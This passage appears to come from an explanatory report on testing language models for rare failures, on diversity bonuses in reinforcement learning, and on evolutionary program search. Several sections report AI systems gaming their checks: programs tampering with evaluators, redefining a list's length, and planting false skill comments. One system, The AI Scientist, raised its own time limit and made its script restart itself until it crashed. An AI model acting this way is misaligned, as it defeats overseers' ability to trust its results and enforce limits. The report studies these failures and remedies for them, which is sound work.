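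Testing a model with one greedy answer per prompt can miss most of the prompts that sometimes lead to harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with sampling 10,000 answers per prompt at temperature 1 for five open models. Depending on the model, repeated sampling found 6 to 60 times as many prompts that led to at least one harmful answer.

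Running the system at temperature 0 would prevent most of those rare answers. But Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude. Temperature 0 makes the answers to known questions more predictable, but an overseer mostly worries about untested questions.

The number of tests depends on how rare the failure is. If a failure has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least

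n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. A failure that happens once in 100 answers needs 299 tests, one in 10,000 needs about 30,000, and one in a million needs about 3 million. Measuring the rate takes far more. An estimate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, or a million tests for a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, consider plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

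Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 with *importance sampling*. They drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 2 in 10,000. Outside testers often can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

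*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the real model and repeatedly shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event.

Testers also have to cover many prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, then extrapolated the trend among the ten riskiest to many more prompts. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the test prompts, and they can change with the choice of test set.

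For AI agents that work in several steps, the count also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use, counting each try at a stage as one, before testers could no longer be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any stage in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

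## What happens when language models are trained with a bonus for diverse answers?

Unlike a higher temperature, a diversity bonus changes the model itself. Developers use such bonuses mainly because ordinary training tends to narrow a model's answers.

### How training narrows a model's answers

In an extreme case from Dharna and colleagues' collection, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write text with positive sentiment, which a second model scored, and accidentally trained it too hard on that score. Whatever opening the model received, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by sensible steps, but at least once the model wrote a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

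The scoring model probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, so a wedding was the best ending for every story. It also scored each story separately, so the thousandth wedding scored as high as the first. Training on human preferences usually doesn't penalize repetition either. If one joke scores slightly higher than all the others, the model gets the most reward by always telling that one. Of 1,008 jokes that researchers got from ChatGPT in 2023, over 90% were repeats of the same 25 jokes.

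Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described narrow answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and its original title attributed them to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a score learned from people's judgments. A correction now at the top says that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train the model that way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the narrowing was stronger in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in models trained with RLHF.

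Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers were to 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

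These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and those might be similar to each other too.

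Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The other 36 comparisons, most of them rare, included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so developers don't always need to retrain a model for this.

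### Is a narrower model easier to oversee?

Developers want some narrowing in the range of answers a model gives. For example, if a model puts an 80% probability on a statement being true, it should answer "probably" every time, instead of "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth time.

Narrowing also makes individual outputs easier to predict. Anyone who guesses a river will be right about four times in five. But overseers usually worry more about rare outputs, and a model that gives the same answer 80% of the time can still produce something dangerous once in 10,000 answers. Repetition in the other answers doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to find the dangerous one.

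A narrowed model may also be predictable in a way that is of little use. An overseer of the wedding-party model could be confident that a story would reach a wedding, but the story could still contain harmful content before then.

Sameness across models also makes them less useful for checking one another. If three models each get 10% of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of questions. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 10%, and their agreement will make those wrong answers seem more reliable. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models that share training data and methods may not bring real diversity.

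### How a tiny bonus can reward wrong answers

Most recent diversity bonuses work with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a close relative. This form of reinforcement learning suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, producing a group of G answers.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
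3. The method turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group.
4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

The formula for the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, there are no differences to learn from, and every advantage is 0 by convention.

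Suppose all four answers are wrong, but a designer has added a novelty bonus of 0.2 for the most unusual one. The rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.087, so the unusual wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.15/0.087, which is again 1.73. Training reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't stop the model from learning to give new kinds of wrong answers. With a bonus of 0.002, the average and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold, so the advantage is still 1.73. Whenever one answer in a group of G earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of the reward. Some versions add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small bonus would count for less.

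The damage occurs mostly on hard questions. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1, an unusual wrong answer earns 0.2, and two ordinary wrong answers earn 0, their advantages are 1.70, −0.24, and −0.73 for each ordinary wrong answer. Training still discourages the unusual mistake, though less than the ordinary ones.

If GRPO did not divide by σ, the size of the bonus would matter again. The unusual answer in the all-wrong group would get an advantage of 0.15, compared with 0.75 for a lone correct answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a variant of GRPO for a different purpose.

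### Capping the bonus

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, adapted the idea of a curiosity reward to language models. Their bonus is larger when the model's answer was improbable by the model's own estimate:

B = −(1/T) × [log p₁ + … + log p_T]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave them. Because a model could collect this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, the researchers capped it:

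r′ = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

The original reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the bonus, ω sets the weight, α the scale and κ the cap. The experiments used κ = 3. With ω at 1, a correct answer then earns between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong answer earns between −1 and −0.67, so the bonus can't make a wrong answer's reward positive.

But GRPO's normalization can undo this protection. If one wrong answer earns the full bonus and the other three earn almost nothing, the rewards are about −0.67, −1, −1 and −1, and the first answer's advantage is again 1.73. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus makes training discourage confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, but their proof uses the reward before normalization.

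In their experiments, the bonus still raised a small Qwen model's average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6, but only when they removed it later in training. When they kept it at full weight throughout, the average was 48.2, the same as without it.

The bonus, which rewarded the model for answers to which it assigned low probability, also made its mistakes easier to spot. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. That gap shrank and eventually vanished, so a reviewer could no longer use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

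### Paying only for correct answers

A simpler solution to the all-wrong case is to give wrong answers no bonus at all. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used the reward

r′ = r + λ × d × I

where d measures how much an answer differs from the others in its group, λ sets the weight, and I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In an all-wrong group every reward is then 0, and the model learns nothing from it.

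The researchers tried two measures of how much an answer differs from the others. One is based on how few word sequences it shares with them. The other is the fraction of its formulas that appear in no other answer, so a solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. The researchers also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training.

The researchers compared giving the bonus to correct answers, to wrong answers and to all answers. When wrong answers were eligible, accuracy fell severely and the answers became extremely long, because a longer answer had more room to differ. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. This is a clear case of reward hacking caused by a diversity bonus.

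With the condition in place, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.7 to 43.1, and its average on three tests outside the training domain from 55.2 to 58.8.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They treat it as the kind of reward described earlier, which is positive for moving to a state with a higher value and negative for moving back. That guarantee normally requires every attempt to end at the same value. Here the rewards add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which varies between answers, so the bonus can change which answer is best. The correctness condition therefore protects better against this than the proof does.

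### Adding the bonus after normalization

Even if only correct answers can earn the diversity bonus, training can discourage correct answers to easy questions. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct and the most unusual one earns an extra 0.2. The rewards are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and normalization gives the three ordinary answers an advantage of −0.58. Training then discourages them as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers.

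Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, avoid this by normalizing the ordinary rewards first and adding the bonus afterward:

A′ = A + γ × I × (1 − c)

Here A is the ordinary GRPO advantage and γ sets the weight of the bonus. I is again 1 only for a correct answer, and c is the answer's similarity to the closest answer in a memory of the current group and recent correct answers to the same question. The memory works like the archive in novelty search, so a solution method earns a smaller bonus once the model has used it.

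The table shows the advantages under each design when one unusual answer out of four earns a bonus of 0.2. The first number is for that answer, and the second is for each of the other three.

| Group | Bonus for any answer | Bonus for correct answers only | Correct answers only, added after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four wrong | 1.73, −0.58 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All four correct | 1.73, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.2, 0 |

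Researchers usually report the results of training with a diversity bonus as *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In ExTra's main experiment, a small Qwen model's average pass@1 on six mathematics tests rose from 47.1% to 52.0%, and its pass@16 rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Part of the gain came from a second technique, which restarts failed attempts from a promising midpoint. With the novelty bonus alone, pass@1 was 51.1% and pass@16 was 70.6%.

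Because the bonus keeps its size in this design, the results depend heavily on its weight, γ. Raising γ from 1 to 5 cut pass@1 to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both lower than with no bonus. Each group had six answers, so the only correct answer in a group got an advantage of √5, or about 2.24. At γ = 5, novelty could add as much as 5, enough to outweigh correctness.

### Measuring novelty inside the model

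Differences in wording can be superficial. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, looked instead at the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They averaged these over all of an answer's tokens to get a list of numbers, h, and gave the answer a bonus of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_G h_Gᵀ

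Here h₁ to h_G are the lists for all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other answers share. Suppose three answers have h = (1, 0), a fourth has h = (0, 1), and λ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Each of the three matching answers gets a bonus of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the fourth gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In this simple case, the bonus works much like one based on visit counts.

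Training with the bonus restored variety that plain GRPO had removed. The plain GRPO model beat the original model when each had a few attempts per problem, but fell behind when they had many. The model trained with the bonus matched or beat the original even with many attempts. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it solved as many with 80 attempts per problem as the plain GRPO model did with 256.

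This result is harder to reconcile with the damage that Hu, Zhang and colleagues saw, because the reward formula doesn't require an answer to be correct. One possible explanation is that the reward is averaged over tokens, so longer answers don't automatically earn more. In a separate test, however, Tuyls and colleagues used the measure to pick varied answers from a pool, and it stopped helping when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct.

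They also measured how probable each trained model's answers were under the original model. Plain GRPO made answers more probable, and the bonus made them less probable. If we treat the original model as a stand-in for someone who learned what to expect by testing it, the bonus made the trained model harder to predict. That person could also test the new model once training had ended.

Selecting varied answers from a pool that a model has already generated avoids retraining. The model is unchanged, so any condition that holds for all its outputs also holds for the selected ones. In one experiment, researchers selected from protein sequences that a separate model had generated. To find a plausible sequence, they checked an average of 240.3 when choosing at random and 6.7 when choosing for variety. They judged plausibility with software, not laboratory tests.

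### Measuring surprise against a frozen model

In the methods described so far, what counts as a new answer changes as the model trains. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, instead measured novelty against a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. An answer's surprise score, s, is the average of −log p over its 100 most surprising tokens, where p is the probability that the frozen model gives each token. The score uses only these tokens because the answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them so predictable that an average over the whole text would hardly differ between answers.

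The reward for a correct answer is then

R = r + 0.1 × z, with z = (s − μₛ)/σₛ

where μₛ and σₛ are the average and standard deviation of s among the correct answers to the same question. The researchers limited z to between −2 and 2, so the bonus could add or subtract at most 0.2. Wrong answers got no bonus.

In one study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model explore fewer alternatives. It proposed tentative ideas 70% less often than before training and abandoned failing approaches 80% less often. With the bonus for diverse answers, the model abandoned failing approaches as often as it had before training and proposed tentative ideas about 60% as often.

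Pass@32 on these problems was 36% with the bonus and 29% without it. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance. On the puzzles themselves, with each model measured at the point in training where it did best on them, single-attempt accuracy was higher with the bonus on two of the four types, but lower on the other two, at 47% instead of 57% on one and 50% instead of 79.5% on the other.

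A frozen model is a fixed reference, so overseers can study it before training begins and calculate how much bonus any correct answer would receive relative to another. But the bonus still rewards the new model for departing from the behavior they studied.

The five bonuses therefore reward different things, even though researchers often describe them all as encouraging exploration:

| Method | What it compares an answer with | What it rewards | Can a wrong answer earn it? |
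|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | The current model's expectations | Surprise | Yes |
| Hu, Zhang and colleagues | Other answers in the group | Diversity | No |
| Hu, Jia and colleagues | The group and recent correct answers | Novelty and diversity | No |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Other answers in the group | Diversity | Yes, by the formula |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | A frozen model's expectations | Surprise | No |

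### Loopholes, refusals and honesty

Limiting the diversity bonus to correct answers works only as well as the check for correctness. If the checking program accepts some wrong answers, a model that finds one loophole can earn a bonus for finding another. Under ordinary training, the model would tend to settle on whichever loophole worked best, so a diversity bonus could give an overseer more kinds of cheating to look for.

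The problem is likely to be worse for tasks such as writing fiction, where no program can check the answer. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on scores from a judge that used a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve by an outside judge's standards. A diversity bonus that depended on those scores would have rewarded different ways of getting high scores from the first judge.

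Their own remedy was to have the judge compare stories in pairs and to add a new criterion every 100 training steps, rather than to use a diversity bonus. The model kept improving for longer and its output stayed more varied, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Tuyls and colleagues leave to future work the problem of encouraging exploration when answers can't be checked, while limiting reward hacking.

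None of the five papers on these bonuses reports a test of refusals or honesty in its main text. The closest result is Dai and colleagues' finding about confidence, but it concerns the model's internal probabilities, and a model can state a falsehood at any level of internal confidence.

Three of the five teams (Dai et al.; Hu, Zhang et al.; and Hu, Jia et al.) switched off the usual GRPO penalty for drifting from a reference model, so nothing in the training objective directly preserved the model's other habits, which is a reason to check whether they changed. A bonus that made refusals more varied could also interfere with safeguards that rely on familiar wording, such as Howard and colleagues' list of refusal openings, even if the model refused just as often.

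Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with the bonus and one without. They would send both copies the same harmful requests many times and compare how often each refused and in what words. To test honesty, they could ask questions the original model answered correctly and count how often each copy now gave a false answer. To test for reward hacking, they could train another pair with a checker that had several known loopholes and count how many each copy found. Each comparison would need several training runs, because two copies can differ by chance even without a bonus.

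## Can checking a surprising result replace predicting it?

A diversity bonus that goes only to correct answers depends heavily on the program that decides which answers are correct. Some systems that search for new mathematics and algorithms depend on such a program even more. In these systems, a language model produces thousands of proposals that nobody tries to predict, and the system keeps the ones that pass the check.

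### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Researchers at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which evolves short computer programs, and later AlphaEvolve, which does the same on a larger scale. Both repeat this loop:

1. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
2. The model writes altered versions of them.
3. An *evaluator*, a scoring program that the user normally supplies, runs each new version and gives it a score.
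4. The system stores the versions that score well, and later rounds start from them.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists the main differences between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch changes a single function of up to 20 lines and uses millions of outputs from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs, but it benefits from stronger models.

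If the system always started from the highest scorer, the population would soon consist of near-copies. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a common safeguard called *islands*. The system keeps several separate populations, which evolve independently and occasionally exchange their best programs. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, so a program can survive without being the best overall. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands with at most five programs each, and drew 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs.

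FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points that contain no line, on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and adding any of the other five points would complete a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

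FunSearch's language model wrote a function that gave each point a priority, rather than listing points directly. The researchers then used these priorities to build a set. Alex Novikov, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the team hadn't expected it to do so well, because the model was simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

The researchers could also read the winning programs. One program treated certain positions alike, which led them to discover a symmetry in the sets it built. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and soon found much larger ones. This produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of cap sets.

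Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short for the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while the team usually needed a day or two.

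### When a check is enough

A proposed cap set is a finite list of points, and only its size and whether it contains a line matter. A computer can quickly test all of the roughly 22 million groups of three points in a set of 512. If none of them forms a line, it doesn't matter how strange the program that produced the set was or whether anyone could have guessed the result.

If a check covers everything that matters, nobody needs to predict the solution. The check rejects everything that lacks a certain property, which provides the third grade of predictability, predicting a property. For example, an overseer may be unable to predict the next cap set or how often FunSearch will find one, but still knows that every set the evaluator accepts will contain no lines.

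Checking works better for finished objects, such as cap sets, which don't change, than for systems that go on acting. A controller for a machine will meet situations that the check didn't include. It can also have effects that the check doesn't measure, as when the tokamak controller kept the plasma stable but strained the reactor.

Even in mathematics, a score can cover only part of a claim. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in grids whose side length is a prime number. They wanted a method for building these sets that worked for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only finitely many. They therefore gave promising methods to another AI system, Deep Think, which derived a formula for the size of the sets and proved it correct.

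In three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, translated one such proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs in four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check those proofs by hand.

In October 2026, a machine-checked proof overturned an assumption behind many results in computer science. The assumption concerns how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every choice of values can take up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that the time needed to answer this question must grow exponentially in the worst case.

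OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n, the algorithm takes less time than cⁿ for any fixed c above 1. OpenAI reports that a computer has verified a version of the result in Lean (Szeider, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

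People could trust this result without predicting it or knowing what the model's training had rewarded. The proof would also have passed the checker if a person had written it.

People still had to read the statement that the computer had verified, to check that it was the right one. Szeider found that it correctly expresses the intended result, although it gives a weaker bound on the running time. That bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

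Szeider also worked out that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. The proof check doesn't cover this. No computer could store an input that large, so the proof settles what is possible in principle but doesn't provide a faster way to solve real problems.

### The state that should have been impossible

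A check in quantum optics led to a discovery because it didn't include an expert's expectations. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that assembled virtual experiments from laboratory components and calculated the quantum state each would produce. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) describes how Melvin added useful combinations of components to its toolbox so later experiments could build on them.

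Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with matching colors. If there are three possible colors, the photons in a pair can both be red, both green or both blue, which physicists call three-dimensional entanglement. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so Krenn assumed nine dimensions was the limit. A week later, the program found a state with ten dimensions.

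Krenn and the physicist Anton Zeilinger needed several days of discussion to understand why. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, but in the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and the two possibilities were in superposition. The crystal the photons came from was then an additional property that could be entangled. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn hadn't known about it.

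Melvin calculated each state from the known behavior of the components, and nothing in those calculations set a limit of nine. If Krenn had added a filter to reject any result above nine as an obvious error, the program would have thrown the discovery away.

A check can also miss what is most interesting about a result. Quanta Magazine reports that five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. When they studied the program it produced, they found it was building high-dimensional cubes, a structure nobody had asked for or noticed in 50 years of work on the subject. The score measured only the quantity, so people had to recognize the cubes.

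### How programs got past their checks

FunSearch's evaluator has to run a program to score it, which gives the program a chance to interfere with the scoring. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that some programs altered their own inputs or changed variables they shared with other code. Others returned complex numbers to scoring code written for ordinary ones, or returned special cases that the code handled badly, such as lists of identical vectors. In one case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

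AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but its programs can influence what the evaluator measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". The programming language Python allows this, so an evaluator that checks the list's length gets whatever number the program's code returns.

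Programs can also exploit gaps in a check without interfering with it. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. Then cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

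ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, checked correctness well but diversity poorly. One language model wrote a puzzle and its solution, and the system confirmed that the solution worked. A second model read the code and listed which of ten programming skills the puzzle required. These labels determined the puzzle's place in an archive modeled on MAP-Elites, which the system tried to fill with puzzles for every combination of skills.

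In a test that started with three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to its code saying that a puzzle required skills such as tree traversal or string manipulation, even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied these skills into its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so ACES seemed to produce a wide variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

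In several of these cases, the program being tested supplied some of the information used to score it, such as the length of a list or the description of a puzzle. It is safer for the evaluator to measure such things itself.

Checking results also doesn't control what a system does before it has a result. The AI Scientist uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers about them. Its developers limited each run to two hours. When one set of experiments took too long, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself again and again until it crashed.

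A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could have missed both changes. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability. Enforcing the time limit from a separate program that the system can't edit would be more dependable.

### What the remedies achieved

Most of these repairs closed one loophole after somebody had found it. Researchers have also tried more general remedies, with mixed results.

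Bäuerle and colleagues gave users two tools for catching problems before starting a search that could take days: an AI critic that compared each planned experiment with a list of known loopholes, and a quick test stage that let them inspect sample results. Users found the critic helpful, but loopholes remained common. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well the tools work. They didn't compare experiments with and without the critic, so we can't tell how many loopholes it prevented.

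Ishibashi and colleagues built the check into the search itself. Their system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read each program after it is scored and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use flagged programs to produce new ones. They tested Vesper on fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. They ran each setup twice, with 40 million tokens per run. In some setups, the agents could also consult a record of earlier attempts.

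| Model | Record of earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more inspection, although they compared only two models. The inspection didn't raise the best score in any setup. It also used tokens that could have gone toward the search, which may explain why the weaker model did worse with inspection.

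For the last column, the researchers excluded exploits with a much simpler rule. They ignored every score above 3, because without inspection the stronger model's programs had reached scores above 10 billion. This rule can't reject a real solution, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1, which means the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. This limit is proven, unlike Krenn's limit of nine, which was only an assumption. The rule would still miss an exploit with a believable score, such as 2.7, though an inspector might catch it.

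A more thorough check can remove almost all of an apparent advantage. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The best evolved program seemed to do 5.06 times as well as the best program from *independent sampling*, in which a model writes every program from scratch. But the evolved program had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. When the researchers reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

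Rerunning a program doesn't expose every exploit. In a task about sending data cheaply across a network, the scorer took its prices from the program's own description of the network, so each rerun produced the same false price. The researchers had to compare the description with the real network to find the problem.

In two mathematical tasks, the scorers validated the output themselves, and the researchers found no exploits among the best programs from 240 runs. The best program was an exploit in 3 of 120 runs of the scheduling task and in 22 of 120 runs of a task about managing requests to a language model. The tasks differ in other ways too, so validation may not explain the whole difference.

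Researchers can also hold back some of the test data until the search is over, so that the search can't adapt to it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the designs on separate prompts that were different in kind from the training prompts and sometimes much longer. One of AlphaEvolve's designs outperformed the existing designs they compared it with.

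A classifier that relied on quirks of the training prompts would probably have done worse on these tests, but the result doesn't show how many false successes the tests would catch. The tests would also become less useful if researchers kept using the scores to choose designs, because the held-back data would then become part of the search.

### How much does variety contribute?

Variety may matter less in these systems than their design suggests. Researchers often justify evolutionary search by comparing it with independent sampling when both generate the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues point out that this comparison favors evolutionary search. Evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each new program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

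They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens and removed the exploits. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and in one of those 12 sampling did slightly better. Evolution did 23% to 28% better in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal of that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, repeated edits to a good program kept improving it.

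These results came from GPT-5 mini, and the size of evolution's advantage depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the two mathematical tasks showed a similar pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution did 30% better on average across the other three tasks. On the network task, where it had shown almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini, it did 53% to 59% better. The main comparison ended while evolution's scores were still rising, so a longer search might favor it more.

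Even when evolution does better than independent sampling, variety may not be the reason. Evolution builds on earlier programs and also keeps a varied population of them, and this comparison removes both at once. Oved and colleagues mention Beck and colleagues, who argue that a system can do without an archive and sample edits to the best verified solution instead.

Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Georgiev and colleagues found that a search using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper models as well, perhaps because different models suggest different approaches. A simple method may be enough to get this benefit. Vesper uses islands without MAP-Elites, and its best score on the circle problem was slightly higher than AlphaEvolve's 2.6358. But Vesper also used a different language model and let its agents test and correct their code,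 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites.

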